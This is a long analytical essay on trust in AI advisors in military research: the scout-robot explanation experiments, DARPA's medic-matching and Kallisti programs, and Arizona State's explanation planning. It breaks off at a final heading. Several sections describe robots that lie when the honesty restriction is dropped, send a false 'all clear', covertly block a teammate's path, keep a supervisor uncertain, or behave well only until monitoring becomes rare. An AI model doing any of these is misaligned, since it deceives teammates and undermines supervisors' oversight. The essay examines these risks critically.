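The fourth ASIST study could not show whether players had good reasons to trust their advisor, because nobody graded the advice. Years earlier, the University of Southern California and the US Army Research Laboratory had run experiments that avoided this problem by controlling when a simulated scout robot would be wrong. The robot explained its advice, which gave people reasons to trust or doubt it. DARPA's In the Moment program instead offers people an algorithm that decides as they would have.

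### Turning a POMDP into sentences

In the simulation, a person and a robot search buildings in a foreign town. The robot scans each building with a detector for nuclear, biological and chemical (NBC) weapons, a camera that can spot gunmen, and a microphone. It declares the building safe or dangerous, and the person decides whether to put on protective gear before going in. Anyone who enters a dangerous building without gear dies, and the team has to start the town again. But the gear takes about 30 seconds to put on and as long to take off, so wearing it in every building is slow.

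The robot decides what to declare by solving a POMDP. For *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) wrote sentence templates for each part of the model, and the robot fills them in during the mission.

| Part of the POMDP | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | What the robot can declare | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
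| States | What may be true of the building, and how likely the robot thinks it is | "I am 78% confident about this assessment." |
| Transition probabilities | What is likely to happen next | "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured" |
| Observations | What the sensors picked up | "My sensors have not detected any NBC weapons in here." |
| Observation probabilities | How reliable the sensors are | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." |
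| Rewards | What the robot's choice gains or costs | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." |

To get the probability of injury, the robot adds up the risk across all the possible states:

P(injury) = Σ b(s) × P(injury | s, no gear)

Here b(s) is the probability the robot assigns to state s. If it assigns a 33 percent chance to chemicals being present, and chemicals always injure an unprotected person, the figure in the sentence is 33 percent. The explanation describes the model accurately, but the model can still be wrong about the building.

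### The value of a teammate's safety

The robot's reward goes up when the team has searched every building and when its teammate is healthy, and goes down as time passes. Wang and colleagues note that designers can change the robot's "benevolence" toward its teammate by changing the weights on these goals. A robot with a low weight on health may let her enter risky buildings to finish sooner, while one with a low weight on time may keep scanning until it is almost certain.

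In an invented case, the robot estimates a 10 percent chance that a building contains gunmen. Its designers have set a penalty of 100 points for the teammate's death and 5 for the delay. Declaring the building safe has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 100 = 10 points, which is more than 5, so the robot declares it dangerous. If the designers cut the penalty for her death to 40 points, the expected penalty falls to 4, and the robot declares the same building safe. In both cases it can truthfully report a 90 percent chance that the building is safe, and she could not learn from that statement that the robot now gives her life less weight. The sentence about rewards may not help either, because its wording depends on whether each expected reward is positive or negative, not on its size.

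Wang and colleagues did not test whether people would notice such a change. They designed the robot's explanations to convey its ability, not its benevolence.

### Whether explanations helped people reject wrong advice

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill recruited 160 people online for the main experiment and analyzed data from 140. Only one was an active service member. Each person completed three missions of eight buildings with one of six robots. Three of the robots were always right. The other three had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so they sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. Each robot either gave no explanation, stated its confidence, or reported what its three sensors had picked up.

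| Robot | Explanation | Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | Compliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | None | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% |
| Faulty | Confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% |
| Faulty | Sensor readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% |
| Always right | None | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Always right | Confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| Always right | Sensor readings | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% |

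Explanations made no significant difference when the robot was always right. When the robot was faulty, both kinds of explanation led to significantly more trust and more correct decisions, but the rise in compliance was not significant. The share of successful missions rose from 52 percent to 97 percent with confidence statements and to 94 percent with sensor readings.

Higher trust in a faulty robot could mean that the explanations had simply made people more obedient. Wang and colleagues do not report how often people followed wrong advice, but their figures allow an estimate. When the advice is right, following it is the correct decision, and when it is wrong, ignoring it is. Compliance and correct decisions can therefore differ only because of how people respond to wrong advice:

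share of wrong advice followed = ½ + (compliance − correct decisions) ÷ (2 × error rate)

The faulty robot was wrong 16.7 percent of the time. By this formula, people followed about 57 percent of its wrong advice when it gave no explanation, 28 percent when it stated its confidence and 34 percent when it gave sensor readings. They followed about 78, 96 and 91 percent of its right advice in the same three conditions. So the explanations helped people reject wrong advice, but total compliance still rose a little because right advice was five times as common. These estimates are rough because people who died in the simulation had to search the same buildings again, which may have changed their mix of right and wrong advice.

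People also lost little by rejecting wrong advice in this task. The robot's only mistake was to declare a dangerous building safe, and anyone who doubted it could put on the gear and lose a minute. In a rescue where doubting the robot meant abandoning a victim, people might reject less of its wrong advice.

Explanations helped only when people could act on them. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that reported the weapons detector and the camera but left out the microphone. When a faulty camera misses a gunman, the microphone may still pick up a suspicious conversation. Without the microphone's report, people could not tell which "safe" verdicts to doubt. Trust in the faulty robot stayed at 4.28, and by the same formula people followed about 59 percent of its wrong advice. Encouragingly, this suggests that people don't trust a machine more just because it gives reasons.

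The comparison has two problems. Wang and colleagues added the two useful explanations in a second round of recruitment, so the people who received them joined at a different time from the group without explanations. And all 18 people whose incomplete data they discarded had received an explanation. If careless people were more likely to give up when they had more to read, the explanations would look more effective than they were. But 18 people are probably too few to account for such a large rise in successful missions.

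### Trust in a robot that is sometimes wrong

With confidence statements, people trusted the faulty robot about as much as the perfect one. Their trust didn't match its reliability, but Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the robot more because it was more useful, and the results support this. A robot that is wrong one time in six can be as useful as one that is always right if it signals when to doubt it, and people who worked with the faulty robot made just as many correct decisions. Wang and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people read an explanation of the machine's errors before they started. That explanation raised trust without helping people spot the errors.

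In *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues later examined how trust changed during the missions among 105 people who had worked with the faulty robot. Those who ignored its wrong advice and then followed its next correct advice trusted it most. The correlation between trust and correct decisions rose from 0.26 in the first mission to 0.54 in the third, while the correlation between trust and compliance never exceeded 0.28. By contrast, players in the fourth ASIST study rated their advisors almost independently of results. One possible reason for this difference is that the scout robot's advice was about a single building, and people learned whether it was right as soon as they went in.

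Wang and colleagues want robots to use such patterns to estimate a teammate's trust during a mission and adapt their explanations. Such estimates, like the player profiles in the fourth ASIST study, could help correct misplaced trust or exploit it.

### The experiment with military students

The next experiment used people closer to the intended users. In *Is It My looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues worked with the US Military Academy and tested 61 students from a military college. Each student completed eight missions of 15 buildings, with a different robot each time. The robots were right about 12 of the 15 buildings. Gear took 40 seconds per building to put on and take off, so wearing it in every building would have used up the students' ten minutes.

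| | No explanation | Confidence statement |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Compliance | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69.0% | 85.1% |
| How well students felt they understood the robot (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Correctly named the faulty parts | 41% | 28% |

Here explanations raised trust but lowered compliance, which is strong evidence that the two are different. By the formula above, students without explanations followed practically all of the wrong advice, and those with confidence statements followed about 35 percent of it. These students made the right decision 85 percent of the time, which is better evidence of good calibration than the match Wang and colleagues cite between 78.9 percent compliance and a robot that is right 80 percent of the time. A student who followed a random 80 percent of the advice would make the right decision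 only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

The last two rows of the table are more worrying. With confidence statements, students felt they understood the robot better but were worse at identifying what was wrong with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that students without explanations had to work out the fault for themselves, while the others let the robot's confidence guide them.

The confidence figure helps only if it drops when the robot is wrong. It dropped in these experiments because the faulty sensor disagreed with the working ones. If all the sensors missed the danger, or if someone altered the software to report 95 percent every time, students who relied on the number would have little other information to judge by. A supervisor could catch this by comparing stated confidence with results, since a robot that claims 95 percent confidence and is right 80 percent of the time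 is overconfident. But the supervisor would need records from many buildings, and people could already have died because of the robot's first errors.

The experiment also tested apologies. Some robots admitted each mistake and promised to update their algorithms after the mission, but the students never saw any improvement. The promise had no significant effect overall, though it may have raised trust slightly, from 2.86 to 3.13, when the robot gave no explanation. Students initially put less trust in robots that looked like dogs, but the difference disappeared after the first mission.

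### Matching an algorithm to a medic

Experienced medics may disagree about whom to treat first after a mass-casualty attack without any of them being clearly wrong. DARPA's *In the Moment* describes a program that studies whether people are more willing to delegate such decisions to an algorithm that decides the way they do. Turek (2024), of DARPA, defines trust for the program as this willingness to delegate, and presents a numerical similarity score as a way to establish "appropriate trust". DARPA sometimes envisions algorithms that do more than advise. A 2025 call for proposals supporting the program, DARPA's *SBIR*, refers to "human off the loop" algorithms and to systems that could work in place of human decision-makers.

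The researchers first measure a person's decision style. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used four attributes:

- how much a medic prioritizes patients according to their moral responsibility for what happened;
- how much the medic favors patients from their own unit;
- how much the medic puts their own safety first;
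- whether the medic tends to search for more casualties or stay with current ones.

The researchers then adjust a language model to match. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes triage scenarios in which each answer represents a high or low level of some attribute, such as risk aversion. The model receives a target level, and its answer counts as correct if it matches that level, even if another answer would save more patients.

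DARPA (2022) planned a blind test in which medical professionals would see decisions by a matched algorithm, an unmatched one and a human, without knowing which was which, and say which they would delegate to. McVay and colleagues report results from 64 military medical personnel, most of them combat medics, who each rated decision-makers that ranged from similar to dissimilar to themselves. Similarity predicted trust, but the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.23, so it accounted for about 5 percent of the variation. But when participants had to delegate to either a matched algorithm or the unmatched baseline, they chose the matched one 85 percent of the time.

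The measured styles also predicted whom medics treated and evacuated first in virtual reality, so they were not just a product of the questionnaire. But medics had to choose between two algorithms, so their choices cannot show whether they would rather have kept the decision themselves.

Similarity also raised trust in a DARPA-funded pilot study of 263 civilians without medical training. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) had each participant make a triage decision and then showed them an algorithm's decision in a similar case. If the algorithm had made the same choice, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great (p = 0.02).

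Smith and colleagues also varied whether the algorithm's explanation was displayed, hidden behind a button or absent. They conclude that explanations had the greatest effect on people who already agreed with the algorithm. Their regression does not support this, because none of the effects of explanation was significant and the estimates suggest a larger effect on people who disagreed. Compared with an explanation behind a button, having none lowered the odds of a higher rating by 36 percent among people who disagreed with the algorithm and by about 10 percent among those who agreed.

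Britain's defense laboratory, Dstl, also tried the method at two bases in October 2025, according to its account, *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. Participants reviewed decisions by a "medic" and learned only afterward that it was an AI. The account gives no results.

### Whether the willingness was warranted

In the Moment's results therefore suggest that similarity makes people more willing to delegate to an algorithm. McVay and colleagues report how closely the algorithms matched people, how much people trusted them and which ones they chose, but not whether patients would have done better. The results therefore do not show that the medics were right to prefer the more similar algorithm.

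Basing trust on similarity has a reasonable defense. If no answer is right, nobody can grade the decisions, and a medic who has to hand over a choice between two patients may sensibly want it made by her own standards. Similarity then helps make the algorithm suitable for her, as well as giving her a reason to trust it.

But a triage decision also depends on facts, such as how badly each patient is bleeding and how long the patient can wait, and an algorithm with the right priorities can get these wrong. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that a person deciding whether to delegate should consider how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the person's own, and which problems it can reach and solve. An agent with different values can be the better choice if it is accurate enough.

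Suppose algorithm A shares a medic's priorities in 95 percent of cases but misjudges 30 percent of injuries, while algorithm B shares them in 80 percent of cases and misjudges 5 percent. If a good decision requires both the right priorities and the right medical judgment, and the two are independent, A makes good decisions 66.5 percent of the time and B 76 percent. But in a written scenario that states everyone's injuries, the medic sees only the difference in priorities and will probably choose A.

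Similarity can also hide a shared fault. A medic who strongly favors her own unit will tend to trust an algorithm that does the same. She is also the person least likely to object when it passes over patients from other units, who have no say in which algorithm she is matched with.

*Moral (Mis-)alignment in AI* (2026) relates such effects to similarity-attraction theory, which holds that people find others more trustworthy when they seem to share their values. Someone who wanted a medic's trust could exploit this by setting an algorithm to imitate her style during testing, then changing its priorities once she had delegated to it. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the program's contractors, says that the company's algorithms are open source, so outsiders can study how the matching works. To detect such a change, they would still need access to the settings and decisions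 of the version in use. The medic might not be watching those decisions herself, since the human is off the loop.

### Recent evidence on reliance

The scout robot's explanations gave people some information about whether its advice was right, but a match between a person and an algorithm mainly shows that the algorithm would choose as the person does. Recent studies of civilian tasks suggest that neither explanations nor similarity reliably protects people.

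*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that explanations can make people accept an AI's answer whether or not it is correct, and that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may examine its reasoning less closely. The second finding is a particular problem for In the Moment, which aims to produce agreement. In the paper's own experiment, 121 people saw advice on everyday dilemmas from three advisors. One matched their values only in the decision it recommended, one only in the reasons it gave, and one in both. When choosing whom to ask, people most often (40 percent of the time) picked the advisor that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision, which suggests that many people seeking advice don't want an advisor that matches them completely.

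Preferences shifted toward the fully matched advisor when participants considered giving the advisors new tasks. But the share of choices that rejected all three advisors rose from 12 percent for consulting one to 38 percent for letting one act on its own. McVay and colleagues' forced choice didn't let participants reject every option, so its 85 percent may be a poor measure of how many medics would let an algorithm take over. However, the tasks in Park and colleagues' experiment were hypothetical, and a medic with 30 casualties has more reason to delegate than someone deciding whether to attend a birthday party.

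Professional training does not remove the problem either. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared physicians' trust in two versions of an OpenAI model. Their trust was better calibrated with the version that worked as an agent. Even with that version, the rate of over-reliance (trusting an incorrect output) was 23.9 percent, while the rate of distrusting a correct output was 4.6 percent.

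People may also be slow to correct misplaced trust. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants delegated more to an AI the more strongly they believed in its accuracy, but they changed this belief only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. At that rate, errors that should lower someone's confidence from 90 to 60 percent would lower it only to about 75. A medic who trusts an algorithm because it resembles her could keep much of that trust after it makes several bad decisions.

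Some people are probably easier to mislead than others. *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025) found, in data from 810 participants, that people's reliance on AI varies with how they make decisions, and warns that parts of the population may be more vulnerable. In the Moment's measurements of decision style might therefore carry the same risk as the player profiles.

DARPA could test how much similarity misleads people by adapting the design of the scout robot experiment. Experimenters would give medics a matched algorithm that sometimes misjudges injuries and an unmatched one that does not, using cases where an independent panel agrees on the medical facts. If medics still chose the matched algorithm 85 percent of the time after seeing its mistakes, their trust would be misplaced.

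## When an explanation becomes a white lie: human-aware planning at Arizona State

The scout robot explained its advice by reporting parts of its own model, and it used the same sentences for every listener. A laboratory at Arizona State University instead tailors explanations to the listener. It works on human-aware planning, in which software chooses a robot's actions based partly on what people expect the robot to do. When a plan will look strange to someone, the software searches for the smallest change in that person's beliefs that would make the plan look sensible. This method, called model reconciliation, is honest because of a single restriction, and its inventors pointed out that a robot without that restriction could lie.

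The US military provided much of the money for this research. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) credits the Office of Naval Research and NASA. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book about the laboratory's research, also thank the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Army's research laboratory. They trace their interest in human-AI teams to an earlier Navy project.

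### Two models of one task

Chakraborti and colleagues introduce the method with Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this will see the tucking as a wasted step. The robot then has to either explain its actions or do what the person expects, which isn't always possible and may be slow or, as here, dangerous.

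Call the robot's model R. It is a list of statements about where things are, what the goal is, and what each action requires, changes and costs. H is the person's version of the same list. The robot's plan, π, is the cheapest plan in R. C(π, H) is what that plan would cost if H were true, and C\*(H) is the cost of the cheapest plan in H. The robot needs to explain itself if

C(π, H) > C\*(H)

because the person can then see what looks like a better plan. An explanation E is a set of changes that turns H into a new model, H′. It is complete if

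C(π, H′) = C\*(H′)

so that no other plan looks better any more. The robot searches for the complete explanation with the fewest changes, subject to the restriction

added(E) ⊆ R and removed(E) ∩ R = ∅

The robot may add a statement to the person's model only if its own model contains that statement, and may remove a statement only if its own model does not contain it.

Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot already knows H and that the person is as good as the software at finding the optimal plan. Neither assumption is realistic. Researchers have since developed explanations that work for several possible versions of H at once. People in studies with maps understood these explanations and thought them necessary, according to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), but a false explanation can be just as easy to understand.

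### The blocked corridor

In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) describe a rescue in an earthquake-damaged building. One rescuer is taking a roundabout route, and a teammate asks why. The teammate's map, made before the earthquake, shows a direct way through a door on the left. Rubble now blocks that way in several places, and mentioning only one pile would not explain the detour.

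Suppose the rescuer is a robot, its route is 20 meters long, and the old map shows three shorter routes through the left door, of 10, 12 and 14 meters. A different pile of rubble blocks each of these shorter routes.

| What the robot tells its teammate | Shortest route the teammate can see | How much worse the robot's route looks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 m | 10 m |
| Pile 1 is there | 12 m | 8 m |
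| Piles 1 and 2 are there | 14 m | 6 m |
| All three piles are there | 20 m | 0 m |
| The left door is blocked (false) | 20 m | 0 m |

The smallest true explanation has three parts, while the false one needs only one because all the shorter routes go through the door. The restriction rules out the false explanation because "the left door is blocked" is not in R. If a programmer removes only that restriction, the robot will choose the lie, even without a hostile goal, because the search selects the shortest complete explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues wrote in 2017 that relaxing the restriction would let the planner produce "alternative explanations that it knows are not true, and thus deceive the human".

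Sreedharan and colleagues observe that telling the truth may be easier for a computer than lying, because a liar has far more possibilities to search. If the two models differ in ten places, there are 2^10 = 1,024 sets of true changes, compared with 2^100 sets of changes if the robot may change any of 100 statements. But a search that tries single changes first may still find a lie sooner, so the difficulty of lying is not a reliable safeguard. Such a search would find the false statement about the door within 100 attempts, while an explanation made of three of the ten true differences could take up to 175.

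Besides preventing false statements about doors, the restriction can force an advisor to reveal goals. Goals are also part of a model, so a complete and truthful explanation sometimes has to include them. In the earlier flood example, whoever controlled the advisor secretly counted one official as ten people. If the crews already had an accurate picture of the roads and the victims, no further fact about either would make the detour look best, so the advisor would have to disclose the official's extra weight. Without the restriction, it could justify the detour by inventing a washed-out road.

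### Misleading without a false statement

An explanation can satisfy the restriction and still leave someone with false beliefs, because the robot corrects only what it needs to. For Fetch, the shortest explanation is that the robot must tuck in its arm before moving. This omits the fact that tucking also lowers the torso. If the person later learns that the torso has to be down, the plan will look wrong again, because Fetch never seems to lower it. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that relying on such gaps could count as lying by omission.

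Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also designed a more robust explanation, which stays complete whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. The lie about the door would not be robust if the teammate could learn the true state of the door. But robust explanations can take much longer to find. In one block-stacking problem, the software needed 19 seconds to find the shortest explanation and 1,101 seconds to find the shortest robust one.

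The robot can also influence people before they ask anything. In belief shaping, it chooses what to tell a teammate in order to change what the teammate does. Chakraborti and Kambhampati's example is a rescuer who doesn't know where her teammate is going next. She falsely reports that an area is "already explored and is all clear", which sends the teammate to the other side of the building. The message saves a long discussion over a poor connection. But someone could die if she is injured before she gets to that area, because her teammate will think that somebody has searched it.

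In their other example, a rescuer needs to get through a locked door but has no key. Without sending a message, she blocks her teammate's path on the other side so that the teammate has to unlock the door, and she slips through. The teammate takes a longer route without knowing why. Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this stigmergy, which means coordinating by changing the surroundings instead of communicating. A rule against lying, such as the one in MIT's EPike, would not prevent this tactic. Yet the tactic is clearly covert and would count as manipulation under most of the definitions in the first section, because it bypasses the teammate's judgment.

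Sreedharan and colleagues also apply models of observers to opponents. In one example, a truck has to deliver two of four packages. Two of the packages are at factory A and two are at factory B. An ally can tell which factory a package comes from, but an adversary can't. If the truck loads both packages from A, the ally can work out exactly what it is carrying, while the adversary still has to consider all six possible pairs. The mathematics is the same whoever the observers are, so if a designer put the truck's own supervisor in the adversary's place, the software would look for plans that left the supervisor uncertain about the cargo.

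### What 147 online workers thought

Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked people whether such behavior was acceptable, in a survey funded by the Air Force, the Navy and NASA. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports a total of 147 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who received $1 each. The workers looked at a plan of the damaged building and rated statements on a five-point scale. Of the workers, 49 imagined misleading a human teammate, 48 imagined misleading a robot, and 50 judged a robot that misled a human.

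| Behavior | Opinion at first | Opinion if the teammate would probably find out |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shaping | Split about evenly in all three groups | Hardly changed |
| White lie about the door | Leaned toward approval, with about 60% favorable when the listener was a robot | No longer favorable, except when the listener was a robot |
| Blocking a teammate's path | Mixed between humans, more favorable when a robot did it, and 60% favorable when someone did it to a robot | Less favorable, though still most favorable when done to a robot |

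Most people either agreed or disagreed, so an average would hide the main result, which is that the public has no settled view. Opinions were similar whether a human or a robot misled a human.

The 60 percent figure describes humans lying to a robot, so it is weak evidence about whether a robot may lie to humans. With 48 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 percent. In 2018 Chakraborti and Kambhampati called the opinions about misleading robots "significantly" more positive, and in the published version they wrote "much more".

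The wording probably encouraged approval. The statement about belief shaping said that the lie was fine "since it achieves greater teaming performance", so people who doubted that the lie would help had no good way to answer. The statement about the blocked path used the same words and referred to "untrue information", although nobody says anything untrue in that scenario.

We can also learn very little about soldiers from the survey. None of the workers imagined being lied to by a machine, as a soldier with a lying advisor would be. They had nothing at stake, while a soldier who believes a false "all clear" could be killed. They also judged a single incident, but a soldier may work with the same machine for months and wonder about every later message. Soldiers also pass information on, so a white lie meant for one person could end up in a commander's plan. In 2018, Chakraborti and Kambhampati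 were careful to describe the approval as holding "at the abstract level of the thought experiment".

The drop in support for lying when the teammate would find out is perhaps the most useful result for oversight. It suggests that a recording makes people less comfortable with a lie. The risk of discovery won't affect a planner's choices unless its designers penalize discovery. Even then, the plan that scores best might be to lie only when nobody is likely to check.

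### Should a machine ever lie to its own team?

The argument for allowing white lies is that they can save time, which can save lives in a rescue. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare the robot to a doctor, who may know much more than the patient and has traditionally held back bad news to protect the patient's recovery. A robot with better sensors might likewise know what is best for the team but have no time to explain it.

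They also give reasons to doubt the comparison. Support for deceiving patients has fallen among both doctors and patients. A placebo works only if the patient trusts the doctor, and this trust wears away once people know that doctors deceive them. Trust would wear away faster in a team that works with one machine every day. Patients also expect to recover and stop depending on the doctor, while people who work with machines generally can't expect to stop depending on them.

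Consent is another difficulty. In 2004 British judges held a surgeon liable for not mentioning a 1 to 2 percent risk of paralysis, without requiring the patient to prove that she would have refused the operation. Chakraborti and Kambhampati wonder whether anyone can meaningfully consent to being deceived by a machine. A unit could agree in advance that its robot may simplify what it tells them under fire, but its members could not know which false beliefs they were agreeing to.

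Sreedharan and colleagues say that ordinary users seem open to deception when it is guaranteed to help the team, but ask how anyone could guarantee that. The robot may have a faulty sensor or may have overlooked something. If the lie leads to harm, they expect people to judge the robot more harshly than if it had made an honest mistake.

Even an accurate robot may misjudge the benefit of a lie. Suppose the lie about the door saves 20 seconds, but there is a 1 in 50 chance that the teammate will later need that door and lose 20 minutes by avoiding it. The expected loss is 24 seconds, so the lie does more harm than good even without counting the damage to trust. A planner that considers only the current explanation will leave out this later loss.

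Another weakness of the corridor example as an argument for lying is that a short true explanation was available. The survey also included a question about telling the teammate that the left and right parts of the building don't connect in the upper part of the map. This is true, although the rescuer had not used it to plan the route. Only 15 percent of those who imagined a human teammate objected, and support was even higher in the two groups with a robot. It would make sense to teach robots to summarize before allowing them to lie for brevity.

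A flat ban on untrue statements would be easier to check, because an inspector could compare each message with the robot's model at the time and would not have to estimate what the team would have done otherwise. As the only rule, though, it would be too narrow, because it would still allow selective truths and blocked paths. It may also be too broad if it covers opponents. *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* deals with negotiation, where bluffing is common, and makes the answer depend on whether the situation invites trust. Negotiators may expect to be bluffed, although this varies between cultures. A machine introduced as a teammate clearly invites trust, so this approach would also forbid it to lie to its own team.

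The best policy for teammates is probably to keep the 2017 restriction and add a rule about covert steering. The added rule would be much harder to enforce, because an inspector would have to work out both whether the robot blocked a path and why.

### Earning trust in order to be watched less

The laboratory has also studied how a robot can take a person's trust into account. In *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) say that trust depends on the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will do what the person wants. The person makes this estimate by weighting the chance of success under each model the robot might have by how likely that model seems. Trust is appropriate if the estimate equals the robot's actual chance of success.

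In this framework, the person accepts the robot's decision if

p × (gain from success) − (1 − p) × (loss from failure) > −(cost of refusing)

where p is the person's estimate. If success is worth 50 points, failure costs 100 and refusing costs 10, the person accepts whenever p is above 60 percent. A robot whose real chance of success is 55 percent should be turned down. To get its way, it only has to raise the estimate a little, and a misleading explanation could do that.

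Zahedi and colleagues tested part of this on 123 people, who rated their trust in a robot before and after watching a video of it. Trust rose when the robot lifted a heavy block and fell when it couldn't. It also rose when the robot succeeded in a needlessly roundabout way. In another scenario, people wanted the robot to help a friend win a contest, and in one version of the video it helped the friend's rival. Trust fell among the 18 people who saw this, but not significantly. The result suggests that people may react more strongly to a robot failing than to it helping the wrong person, but the group was too small to show that they don't mind whom it helps.

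*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that plans how its supervisor's trust will develop. The Navy, the Air Force, DARPA and the bank JP Morgan funded the work. For each task, the robot can follow the plan the supervisor expects or a more efficient one that may look wrong. A supervisor who sees the more efficient plan may stop it and lose trust, but one who isn't watching learns only that the robot succeeded, and trusts it more. The robot therefore usually does what the supervisor expects while trust is low, and switches to more efficient plans once trust is high and the supervisor seldom looks.

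In one experiment, 79 people, nearly all students, supervised a robot for ten rounds. In each round, they could watch the robot or label images for extra points. The more they trusted the robot, the less they watched it. Zahedi and Sreedharan estimate that people monitored the robot 72 percent of the time at the lowest of four trust levels and 23 percent at the highest.

| Robot's strategy | Average trust after the last round (0 to 1) |
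|---|---|
| Plans around trust | 0.74 |
| Chooses at random between the expected and the cheaper plan | 0.55 |
| Always follows the cheaper plan | 0.39 |

A robot that always did what people expected gained trust somewhat faster than the one that planned around trust, but the difference was not significant. The robot that followed expectations also had a far higher average total cost, 3,170 compared with 156. Most of this gap comes from a single task, in which the expected route had a cost of 500 and the robot's own route had a cost of 19. In the other three tasks, the cost of the expected route was at most about twice as high, so the savings would usually be much smaller.

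The experiment could not reveal misplaced trust, because the robot's model of the task was always correct and people lost nothing by looking away. Zahedi and Sreedharan also excluded anyone who monitored three rounds or fewer, the people who relied on the robot most. They acknowledge that a robot's model may be wrong in practice, and suggest penalizing the robot heavily for failing unobserved, so that it doesn't build up more trust than it deserves.

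This penalty would protect people from a robot that is unsure of its model, but not from one that is confidently wrong or that serves somebody else. Such a robot could, without lying, behave well only until the checks became rare. A supervisor could remove much of the incentive to do this by checking a fixed share of randomly chosen tasks, however much she comes to trust the robot.

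## Modelling adversaries instead of teammates: the Kallisti program

The Arizona State researchers mainly wanted robots that people could understand, and the truck that kept an adversary unsure of its cargo was a side example. In December 2024, DARPA announced plans for a program focused on adversaries. The announcement, *Theory of Mind*, described software that would model what adversaries know about a situation and predict what they will do next. US officials would use it to find better ways of "deterring or incentivizing actions by adversaries".

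DARPA reasoned that an actor's actions depend on its awareness of the situation, its ideas of risk and reward, and its overall strategy. Software and human experts would together test possible moves in simulation, far faster than people can now. This would give officials more options for influencing adversaries "while preventing unwanted escalation".

### Four versions of the plan

In January 2025 DARPA renamed the program Kallisti. According to The Sociable's *An algorithmic Apple of Discord* (2025), the name is the word on the golden apple that the Greek goddess of strife threw into a wedding, which led to the Trojan War. DARPA's *Kallisti Proposers Day Announcement* (2025) invited companies to a meeting about the program. DARPA then published the call for proposals, *Kallisti* (2025), on February 6 and edited it later that month.

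| Date | What DARPA wanted to model | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| December 9, 2024 | Adversaries' situational awareness, with an "algorithmic theory of mind" | Deterring or incentivizing adversaries without unwanted escalation |
| January 24, 2025 | "Adversarial platform situational awareness" | More options for incentives without unwanted escalation |
| February 6, 2025 | Adversaries' beliefs, risks and rewards, and strategies, again with an "algorithmic theory of mind" | "Deterrence and compellence" |
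| February 26, 2025 | The same as on February 6 | Exploring possible courses of action |

In military usage, a platform is usually a ship, aircraft or vehicle, so the January version could describe software that estimates what a ship's crew can see. The February versions clearly cover beliefs and motives, and no longer mention escalation.

At 5:56 p.m. on February 25, DARPA's program description still included the words "deterrence" (discouraging someone from acting) and "compellence" (pressuring someone into acting). DARPA had removed both by 10:45 the next morning, and the new text doesn't explain why. The edit is weak evidence that the program's aims changed, since *Wanted* (Keller, 2025) had already reported the earlier wording in the trade press. But the final version alone doesn't show whether the software is meant to prevent a conflict or to help win one.

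Kallisti was to last 30 months, in stages of 12, 6 and 12 months, and teams had to meet each stage's targets to continue. For further details, companies had to request an addendum of "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but not public either. Proposals were due on April 4, 2025.

### What happened next

DARPA expected to fund several teams, but no winners or results were public by late 2026. A contracting website's copy of DARPA's call lists no award date. This is only weak evidence that DARPA made no awards, because such sites can be incomplete and DARPA may have chosen teams without announcing it. If work began in the second half of 2025, it would finish in 2028.

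Budget summaries don't settle the question either. The contracting-data site HigherGov does not mention Kallisti in *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*, its summary of a $1.7 billion request for fiscal 2026, or in *Network-Centric Warfare Technology*, its summary of a budget line since merged into Advanced Technology Development. But the site describes most of the projects without naming them, and both lines include classified work that the public budget does not itemize.

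In May 2026 DARPA asked for proposals for DISCORD, another program with a related name. DARPA's *DISCORD* describes software that would generate battlefield tactics from live sensor data, so commanders can act in ways adversaries cannot "poison, stymie, or accurately predict". The two programs seem to share a manager. The Sociable's *DARPA seeks an algorithmic ‘Theory of Mind’ to predict, manipulate future behaviors* (2024) names Eric Davis as the author of the original notice, and Systems Planning & Analysis' *DARPA Form 60 Details* lists Davis as DARPA's contact for the DISCORD meeting with companies. But DARPA does not present DISCORD as a continuation of Kallisti.

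### The case for modeling an adversary

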